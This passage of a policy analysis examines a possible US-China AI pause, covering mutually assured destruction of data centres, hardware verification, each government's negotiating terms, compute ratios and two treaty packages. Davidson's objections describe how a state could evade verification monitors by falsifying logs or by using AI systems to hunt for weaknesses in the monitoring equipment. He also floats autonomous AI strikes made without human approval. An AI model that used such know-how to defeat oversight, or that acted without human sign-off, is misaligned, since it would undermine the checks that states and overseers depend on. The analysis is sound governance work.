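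The host countries would have to agree. Kokotajlo isn't committed to Canada and Mongolia as hosts, and thinks other countries would accept the role in exchange for money, a share of the data centres or access to what happens inside them. A host would also gain power over the US and Chinese governments because it could seize the sites. He expects hard bargaining over who may destroy what, and thinks it could prevent a deal.

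The main argument for the arrangement is that it would undo a build-up of chips that nobody could otherwise reverse. Without it, if the deal collapsed, the race that followed would use every chip added since the deal began. Destroying the new data centres would slow that race to closer to the pace it would have had at the start of the deal.

Kokotajlo also sees an advantage in the enormous damage that destroying data centres would do to both economies. Governments would consider destroying them only when a rival was about to do something worse, such as gain overwhelming power, and would have to settle everything else with ordinary pressure. If the damage were minor, they would threaten to destroy data centres in every trade dispute.

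### Davidson's objections

Tom Davidson of Forethought doubts that a government could detect a breach quickly enough. If AI systems can do the research, the most dangerous stage might last only days. A country could begin in secret, copy the weights and new methods to another site as it went, and keep its lead after losing its data centres. It could also use millions of AI systems to search for weaknesses in the monitoring equipment. Davidson suggests building safeguards into AI systems worldwide to prevent this, but concedes that people improving the equipment would need to look for the same weaknesses.

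A very fast breakout would also upset the balance in Gan's model. Davidson estimates that an intelligence explosion after a collapse in 2033 would take two weeks. If the window were that short, deterrence would need about 0.83 findings a month, 15 times the rate the parties would pay for.

Kokotajlo's answer is the total research transparency in *Plan A*. A company inspected monthly can work unobserved for a month between visits, whereas competitors and foreign governments could read public logs as the work happened and spot a problem almost immediately. This is a good answer for declared sites with honest logs, but it is less convincing against a government that has prepared to falsify its logs, which is the case that worries Davidson.

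Transparency can't reveal work at hidden sites, but Kokotajlo argues that this danger is limited because open projects have far more chips and could move faster. If a secret project with 100,000 chips could reach superintelligence in two years, the open projects could do it in months. Anyone who fears small hidden projects should therefore worry even more about today's large ones. If progress instead depends heavily on compute, hidden projects will be slow and easier to contain. The argument assumes that open projects are free to speed up when they need to, as under *Plan A*. During a complete halt on training, even a slow hidden project would gain ground.

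Davidson's next objection is that the response might come too late. A country preparing to cheat could disable the shutdown codes, disrupt its rival's armed forces and fly in troops to defend its data centres. He proposes keeping each country's military away from the region where its data centres are. A third power would also make enforcement harder. If Europe reached the frontier and put some of its data centres within American reach and some within Chinese reach, the United States could no longer stop Europe alone and would have to rely on China, which might side with Europe.

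Davidson worries most about whether a government would actually punish a cheat by destroying its data centres. The fear of retaliation that makes nuclear deterrence work would here discourage punishment, since a government that destroyed its rival's data centres would lose its own. To prevent rapid rebuilding, it would also have to destroy chip factories and, later in the scenario, the robots that could build new ones. By then these might make up most of the physical economy. The victim would accept all this damage and still might not recover its position, because the cheat might already have moved its best models elsewhere.

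Kokotajlo accepts that governments might lack the nerve to stop a breach. He describes a new American president who believes that researchers have made superintelligence safe and decides to go ahead. Other governments have doubts, but not enough to wreck their own economies to stop it, so they let it happen. He still prefers this to the present situation, because the world would have had several years to study the risks, and terrified governments would have acted. This defence is fair when a country announces its plans and others have time to examine them, but it doesn't help much in a surprise breakout, when leaders would have to decide within days on incomplete evidence.

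Davidson suggests a possible solution, which is to let highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres when they detect a violation, without human approval. This would make the threat more believable, but an error could destroy a large part of both economies. It would also be hard to reconcile with Trump and Xi's agreement in Shenzhen to keep humans involved in major military decisions that use AI.

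Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that false alarms are a problem even with humans in charge. Nuclear submarines can survive a first strike, so a government can wait to check whether a warning is real. Because data centres placed within a rival's reach can't survive a first strike, a government that expected to lose them would be under pressure to use them at once or attack first.

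Mutually assured compute destruction would be of little use in a pause of two or three years. A large data centre takes one to three years to build, so new sites in Mongolia and Canada might open just as the pause ended. If a treaty also banned new clusters, there would be few new data centres to destroy. The arrangement is designed for a long agreement that lets compute grow, but Davidson's doubts that governments would be willing to use it become stronger as that growth makes both economies more dependent on AI. For a short pause, a cap on chips and a credible plan to resume training would give a government a response it was more likely to use.

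### How ready verification is

The equipment needed to detect a breach exists mostly as designs and early prototypes. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes a pilot system on a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The system combines network taps with repeat calculations, the approach proposed for checking inference sites. Amodo is also working on ways to analyse power use and to wipe a chip's memory so that nothing undeclared remains. It expects any real system to combine such tools with intelligence work, audits and whistleblowers.

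Cankaya writes in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that researchers largely agree on what a first version should look like. It would use devices that engineers could add to existing data centres, and it would strictly limit what data may leave the computers that do the checking.

In its design for near-term verification, MIRI suggests that zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a calculation was correct without revealing the data, could later replace the repeat calculations. MIRI treats them as a fallback until the method matures.

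Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle if the equipment works. According to the summary of Kokotajlo's interview, the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and the equipment would add 0.1 to 1 percent to the price of each new data centre. These figures are for equipment that nobody has yet produced in quantity, and they don't account for the commercial and military secrets that inspections might expose.

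The timetable is harder to defend. Friedman criticises *Plan A* for going from immature prototypes to mutual inspections, nearly complete records of the world's AI chips and worldwide enforcement in about three years. He reports that, by the project's own assessment, many essential systems do not exist. The assessment rates core work as either not started or not on track, including physical inspection, large-scale monitoring and protection against side channels (indirect leaks of information through things like power use). The AI Futures Project's *Plan A* team was open about this, publishing a list of further research the day after it released the scenario. The list describes work on converting data centres to inference-only use as partly in progress.

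Friedman also disputes the claim that verification could let the two countries cooperate without trust, because they would still have to trust each side's initial declaration of how many chips it had, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors and whoever settled disputes. Barnett similarly argues that a strong enough suspicion that a rival has defeated the monitoring equipment can make a government lose confidence in it, even without proof.

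Much of the delay comes from a lack of investment, which governments could correct before they agree on anything else. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) find both technical and political barriers to verification, and argue that early research and development would reduce its cost. In Gan's model, halving the cost of monitoring adds almost 13 months to the life of the agreement. The equipment would also be useful under almost any version of a pause, so either government could pay for it before accepting a particular treaty.

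If a pause began in 2027, governments would have to rely mainly on methods that already exist, such as satellite images, sales records, resident inspectors and chips that both sides could see were switched off. These could quickly detect a large training run at a known site. They would be much less reliable against a small hidden project, or one disguised as serving customers in a working data centre. Gan's threshold of a 32 percent chance of detection suggests that imperfect methods might still deter a government that weighs the risk of being caught, but they would not satisfy a government that believed it had to detect every breakout.

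## Which terms Washington and Beijing would accept

Reliable detection would not help if either government refused to sign. Neither Washington nor Beijing has published terms for a pause, but their export rules, speeches and state media indicate their priorities, so we can make informed guesses about how each would respond to a chip cap or a compute ramp.

### The American position

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side in the AI talks, rejected a pause on September 8. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, according to the Center for American Progress. The think tank says a binding Chinese commitment might answer this objection, but Washington might also refuse anyway. Before the September talks, American officials had floated asking AI companies to "police themselves", a much weaker measure than a limit on training.

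Bessent said in May that the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead", according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). An agreement that removed the lead would therefore remove what he regards as the basis for negotiating.

The fullest case for protecting the lead is Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published during the May summit. It argues that tighter controls on chips, and on Chinese companies' copying of American models, could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, compared with four to seven months now. Anthropic thinks a large lead would also help safety, because in a close race companies would feel pressure to release models before testing them properly and governments would hesitate to regulate. It expects a large lead to give the United States more influence over safety in China. Feith (2026), a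 former Trump administration official, made a related argument to the Senate Banking Committee in June, calling compute the factor likely to decide the competition.

Anthropic's chief executive has since called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and proposed principles for legislation in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December analysis of American technology controls, explains how this fits with protecting the American lead. If AI that improves itself is dangerous enough to justify speed limits, the United States can slow down without losing its lead only if China slows too. Strict export controls would slow China without its consent, so a treaty doesn't necessarily follow from this argument.

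Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, remains the best that China can buy under licence. Since November 19, anyone supplying advanced American chips has also needed a licence if the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exemption for some American-owned buyers. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions by renting chips in third countries. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained their flagship models this way in Southeast Asia.

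No federal law yet allows the government to limit how fast AI capabilities grow. The administration does control some releases. It took two Anthropic models off the market for weeks, and OpenAI agreed to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. These measures restrict who may use a finished model but don't stop a company from training the next one.

Public opinion may push Washington further. In an AP-NORC poll from early October, 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly (josefely, *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, 2026). The Democrats won Congress in November, and their leaders described the result partly as a rebuke to an overly powerful technology lobby. But voters who want slower AI may not want a treaty with China. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) calls the consensus for slowing down fragile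 and considers it a blunder to halt progress and then resume "in a worse position". Any American president would have to answer that objection before signing a pause.

### The Chinese position

Xi Jinping has endorsed the general aim of controlling AI. At the launch of the China-sponsored World AI Cooperation Organization, he said governments should ensure that AI is "always under human control" and expressed some openness to international cooperation.

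A post by the state broadcaster CCTV before the September talks set two conditions for discussing AI with the United States. The first was to distinguish genuine security threats from ordinary technological competition. The second was that Washington must prove its rules bind American companies, and must subject those companies to outside audits, before it asks China to restrict models. Many observers read the post as a statement of Beijing's terms, although it does not commit the government. Chinese commentary has also raised joint testing, and possibly joint regulation, of capabilities that could cause serious harm.

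The first condition would allow a limit on dangerous training runs but weigh against a fixed ratio of chips, which Beijing could easily describe as a limit on competition. The Center for American Progress thinks Washington has mostly met the second condition already, because American states are investigating OpenAI and an Illinois law will require outside audits from 2028. That seems generous, since the federal licensing rules are secret and Beijing cannot check how strictly Washington applies them.

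China also has a selfish reason to want American companies under tighter limits. The Center for American Progress suggests that the Communist Party believes it can manage its own labs, and worries more that an American lab will rush out a model nobody can control. Such a model could cause chaos across China and threaten the party's rule.

One American proposal would partly meet the second condition. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest that the United States might regulate its own companies first and then try to extend the rules internationally. They argue that this would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy and weaker methods to steal. But Washington would have to act before it had a Chinese commitment, which Bessent rules out.

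On chips, the Fudan researchers write that China is unlikely to accept "conditional approval" in place of fair market access. The H200 is an example of such approval. By May, the Commerce Department had reportedly allowed about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, or about 750,000 in all. An H200 has more memory than an H100 but about the same speed, so buying the full amount would have increased China's stock of 1.6 million H100-equivalents by nearly half. But US rules give the government a share of the revenue and require the chips to pass through the United States for testing, which raised Chinese fears of tampering.

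Nvidia had delivered none of the chips when the researchers wrote in late May. In November Bessent still spoke of a "paucity of orders", according to AsiaOne, and attributed it to China's effort to build its own chips. The researchers think American conditions are also partly responsible. Chinese companies badly want more compute. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying restricted American chips "huge, really huge". But Beijing seems willing to make its companies wait so that China depends less on the United States.

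Sources disagree about how long they would wait. The Fudan researchers report that Chinese designs made up more than 41 percent of the AI accelerators shipped within China in 2025. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027. Both figures can be right, since the first covers only shipments within China and the second compares two companies' total output. Together they suggest that China's chip industry is winning customers at home while falling further behind Nvidia. The Carnegie Endowment points out that China's drive for self-reliance began long before the American controls, so Beijing would be unlikely to drop it in return for their removal.

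### A frozen ratio or a narrowing gap

The hardest disagreement would be over the ratio of American to Chinese compute. Freezing today's ratio would preserve the American lead, while an equal ceiling would let China erase it. Each government would compare these terms with what it expected to happen without a deal. Rhodium Group has estimated that outcome by comparing compute installed in the United States with all compute available to Chinese firms.

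| American policy | US advantage in 2027 | US advantage in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows strongly | US advantage in 2030 if it grows weakly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser controls, with Chinese firms renting from American cloud companies | 7:1 | 3:1 | 5:1 |
| Strict enforcement, with no H200 sales | 12:1 | 5:1 | 17:1 |

If the two countries froze their chip ratio at 7:1 in America's favor in 2027, then in three of the four cases China would have a worse ratio in 2030 than it could have expected without a deal. China would gain only if American controls were strict and Chinese production was weak. The United States would benefit in the cases where China lost, so a freeze would suit both governments only if Beijing doubted its chipmakers and Washington doubted its controls.

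Rhodium Group considers a muddled path between the two policies most likely, which makes it harder for either side to know what it would be giving up. A government frightened enough of AI might also accept a poor ratio to avoid a race, as both countries do in Gan's model. Neither government has yet shown that much fear in public.

### Salib's threat of throttling

*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib 2026), an October article written with the philosopher Simon Goldstein, begins with this conflict. It argues that China will not agree to a deal that puts it permanently in second place, so the United States must be prepared to threaten throttling to get a mutual deal. Such a threat would make refusal worse for China without changing the deal itself. Washington could threaten to restrict chips and rented compute, or trade in general, and the two threats have different strengths.

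Rhodium Group's figures give a rough measure of the force of a threat to tighten chip controls. Moving from looser controls to strict enforcement raises the American advantage in 2030 from 5:1 to 17:1 if Chinese production is weak, but only from 3:1 to 5:1 if it is strong. The threat would be strongest if Beijing privately doubted its own chipmakers. It may also weaken with time. Under strict enforcement and strong Chinese production, the American advantage falls from 12:1 in 2027 to 5:1 in 2030, so Washington would do better to bargain early.

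The United States also has less left to threaten, because it carried out part of this threat in November. It could offer to relax the new rule, but Beijing would have to believe the relief would last, and it has little reason to. Carnegie notes that Trump won a trade truce from Xi in October 2025 without offering any chips, then allowed chip sales six weeks later without any apparent concession from China. Eleven months after that, his administration tightened the rules again. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably conclude that the controls change for reasons unrelated to how China behaves on AI.

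The broader threat to trade looks weaker. ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans*, from autumn 2025, describes a China that depends less on the American market than it did during Trump's first term and has been willing to withhold critical minerals and magnets. Rhodium Group expects worry about Chinese retaliation to keep Washington from committing fully to strict controls. Analysts quoted in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) think Trump gained little from his three summits with Xi this year and Xi's position improved. Still, ChinaFile says Beijing shares an interest in a stable relationship, so a credible threat to trade would have some effect.

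Salib's premise about permanent second place is plausible, given Xi's ambition for China to lead in AI and the Fudan researchers' insistence on fair access. But China is in second place now and might tolerate staying there for a two-year pause if it could catch up afterwards. A threat could also get China to sign without securing its lasting consent, as happened with Japan and the Washington Naval Treaty. China would then have a similar reason to use the pause to prepare a sprint.

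### What relief from export controls could buy

Washington could also offer relief from export controls, but MacCarthy and Schonander advise against it. They want the controls kept out of the AI talks and oppose trading chips for Chinese restraint. They cite Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official who favours much tighter controls and thinks they would not prevent cooperation on safety.

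This separation makes sense for an exchange of testing methods, because neither country gives anything up. Negotiators could not discuss a stockpile cap separately from export controls, because a cap would set how many chips China may have, which the controls already try to do. The Fudan researchers call chips the most readily verifiable test of each side's sincerity. Trump and Xi left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved in Shenzhen, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

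Relief could take the form of rented compute, chips or chipmaking equipment. For Washington, the main difference is how easily it could reverse each one. An American cloud company can cut off a Chinese customer within hours. Washington can stop future chip shipments, but chips that Nvidia has already delivered stay in China. Delivered equipment can keep producing chips for years.

China would probably value these concessions in the opposite order. The Fudan researchers doubt that it would build critical computing infrastructure on foreign supplies it considers unstable or beyond its control. Rented compute is the clearest example, so the easiest concession for Washington to offer would be worth the least to Beijing. Equipment would be worth the most, but a House committee has already advanced the MATCH Act, which would restrict it further by aligning allies' export controls with American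 ones.

### The terms one by one

The table applies these positions to five possible terms. The last column gives the documented evidence. The gains, losses and counter-offers are inferences from that evidence and from each term's likely effects.

| Term | Effect on the United States | Effect on China | Likely counter-offers (inferred) | What is documented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockpile cap | Keeps its lead under a freeze, but loses growth that its companies want | Gains protection against a widening gap, but has to restrain its own chip industry | US: freeze the present ratio. China: an equal ceiling, or no limit on Chinese-made chips | US controls already restrict China's supply. Fudan researchers reject conditional access |
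| Cluster limit | Gets warning of a Chinese sprint, but loses full use of its largest sites | Loses little at first, because its known sites are smaller | US: limit only new sites. China: one limit for new and existing sites | Opposition to new data centres is growing in the US. Neither government has proposed a limit |
| Shared safety research | Learns about Chinese work, but risks revealing more than it receives | Gains American methods, but has to expose its own laboratories | US: exchange tests and incident reports only. China: joint testing, with audits of American companies | Both governments have agreed to talks. Bessent has said they will share testing methods |
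| Ramp | Avoids a sudden Chinese sprint, but cannot use all its chips at once | Can reach the same training limit as the US, but cannot pass it | US: raise the limit only after safety tests and inspections. China: a minimum time for each step | Bessent says the US can't pause. Xi wants AI under human control |
| Data centres in third countries | Could reach Chinese sites if a deal failed, but exposes its own | Gains legal compute abroad, but within American reach | US: inspected rental from American companies. China: sites at home, with limited inspection | The November rule restricts compute that Chinese firms use abroad |

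The United States and China would benefit from different terms. A cap that held chip stockpiles at today's ratio would favour the United States, while an equal limit on cluster size would restrict it more than China, whose largest known sites are much smaller. The United States could therefore accept an equal cluster limit in exchange for a chip ratio that favoured it.

The ramp offers a similar trade. If both countries face the same limit on the size of a training run, China needs only enough chips to reach that limit, and the United States cannot lawfully use its extra chips to train a larger model. China could therefore match the best permitted American models with far fewer chips. The United States would keep its extra compute to serve customers and as insurance in case the deal collapsed. Washington would give up its lead in models, which Bessent calls essential, but the two countries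 would not have to agree on one ratio for everything.

Shared research also looks unequal, because the United States might expect to give more than it received. Anthropic reports that, as of last year, only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results. The Center for American Progress argues that the United States should publish its alignment and control research anyway, because American users would also be safer if Chinese models used it. The think tank would keep other American technology out of the exchange, citing China's record of appropriating foreign intellectual property.

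### Who gains if Plan A collapses

*Plan A* would move much further towards equality. Tom Davidson of Forethought calculates from the plan's figures that total compute would rise about 10,000-fold between 2030 and 2040. The table shows the plan's expected shares of world compute and the growth they imply given that rise, assuming that the pre-deal shares still hold in 2030.

| | Share before the deal | Share in 2040 | Growth in compute |
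|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 80% | 35% | 4,400-fold |
| China | 8% | 20% | 25,000-fold |
| Rest of the world | 12% | 45% | 38,000-fold |

Salib worries that China would refuse an unequal deal, while Davidson worries that it would accept *Plan A* and then be much stronger if the plan failed. If a race began with the data centres intact, China would have caught up on methods and nearly caught up on chips, so it would be far more likely to win than it is today. Even if each side destroyed the other's data centres, China would keep what it had learned, most likely including the latest chip technology. Davidson fears that Chinese dominance would leave a single dictator ruling the world.

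Despite this objection, he still thinks the plan is worthwhile because *Plan A* reduces the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it raises the risk of Chinese dominance. He would like versions that do more to preserve today's balance of power.

Salib expects China to refuse a deal that preserves today's balance of compute. Davidson sees growth in China's share as a drawback, but it would be a large part of Beijing's reason to sign. A version that held China to a tenth of American compute until 2040 would come close to keeping it in second place permanently.

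The other 45 percent may offer a way around this. Before the deal, the United States has four times as much compute as everyone else combined, but in 2040 the rest of the world, excluding China, would have more than the United States. American and allied compute would total 80 percent if all those countries sided with Washington, but the United States would have only its own 35 percent if they sided with China. An American government worried about *Plan A* could try to place much of the world's new capacity with reliable allies, without asking China to accept a smaller share. That would protect the United States only as long as the allies stayed loyal, and Beijing might well ask to count their chips as American.

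### Two packages

Negotiators would probably have to combine several terms, and the conflict over the ratio suggests two ways of doing so.

The first package combines a proportional freeze with relief from export controls. Both countries hold their chip stocks at the present ratio during the pause, and the United States lets China buy replacements without paying a share of the revenue or sending the chips through American territory. Washington keeps its advantage, and Beijing gets a secure supply and an end to conditions it considers unfair.

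The relief is worth less than it seems, because under a freeze China could buy chips only to replace those that wore out. If it held 1.6 million H100-equivalents and a fifth wore out each year, it could buy 320,000 replacements a year. In May, the United States approved sales of more than twice as many H200s without requiring a freeze. China would therefore be giving up growth in its chip stock in exchange for fewer chips than it had already been offered.

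Washington would need to add to its offer. It could promise to end the freeze on a fixed date and accept equal limits on training runs once the ramp began. China would then be second in chips for only a few years, and would have the same right as the United States to train frontier models. These additions are more valuable than the chip sales, but would probably be harder to get through Congress.

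The second package lets the gap narrow on a schedule, with strict inspection before each step. For example, the American advantage on Rhodium Group's measure could fall from 7:1 in 2027 to 5:1 in 2030. If the American stock stayed level, the Chinese stock could grow by 40 percent over those three years, or about 12 percent a year. A failed inspection would postpone the next increase.

Rhodium Group expects a US advantage of 5:1 without any deal in two of its four cases. Under the schedule, the United States would give up the chance of 17:1 and China the chance of 3:1, which makes it a fairly even compromise on paper. Politically it would be harder for Washington, because a president who signed it would have agreed to lose part of the American lead, whereas Chinese chipmakers can improve without anyone's signature. China would have to open factories and data centres to foreign inspectors,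 whose equipment is still immature. It would surely demand the same access to American companies, since the CCTV post already calls for audits of them.

For a pause of two or three years, the freeze is the more realistic choice if it has a firm end date and is followed by a ramp with equal limits. A government can more easily tolerate an unfavourable ratio when it knows how long it will last. A longer pause would need a narrowing gap, because each extra year would make the freeze look more like permanent second place. The two governments could also agree to a freeze during the pause and convergence during the ramp. China would then have a reason to obey the rules throughout the freeze, since it would lose the later growth if it broke them.

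### What the packages need from others

Neither package would work unless companies and third countries also took the steps in the table below. No company or government listed there has agreed to any of them.

| Party | Proportional freeze with relief | Narrowing gap with inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and other American chip designers | Sell mainly replacements and lose most of their growth | Register every chip, and sell to China only up to its rising limit |
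| Huawei and the Chinese manufacturer SMIC | Stop adding to China's total stock | Expand on schedule and admit foreign inspectors |
| American and Chinese AI companies | Serve their customers with a fixed amount of compute | Open their sites and records to inspectors from the rival country |
| Taiwan | Share TSMC's production records and accept fewer orders | Share the same records while Chinese competitors grow |
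| The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea | Keep restricting chipmaking equipment and report sales of memory | Agree on how much equipment and memory China may buy |
| Malaysia, Singapore and other hosts of data centres | Report Chinese rentals so that they count towards China's limit | Admit inspectors from both countries |

American chip designers would have the most to lose from a freeze, and one of them, Nvidia, has already lobbied successfully against export controls.

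The ramp matters more to AI companies than the freeze. A company that already has plenty of chips could accept a fixed stock for two years, but would object strongly if Chinese competitors reached the same training limit before it had earned back its investment. A smaller company might welcome that limit because it would stop the largest companies from getting further ahead.

The Southeast Asian hosts have the least reason to help. The November rule already makes it harder for them to import American chips, and either package would add inspections. Negotiators could offer easier licences to hosts that reported all their Chinese customers.

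Taiwan would be the most awkward party to include. Inspectors would need TSMC's records to know how many chips exist, but Beijing claims Taiwan as its territory and would not sign a treaty that treated it as a separate state. The United States could collect the records through its export rules, which already require checks by foreign factories that make advanced chips. China would then have to trust TSMC figures relayed by the US government, unless its inspectors could compare them with the chips arriving at American data centres.
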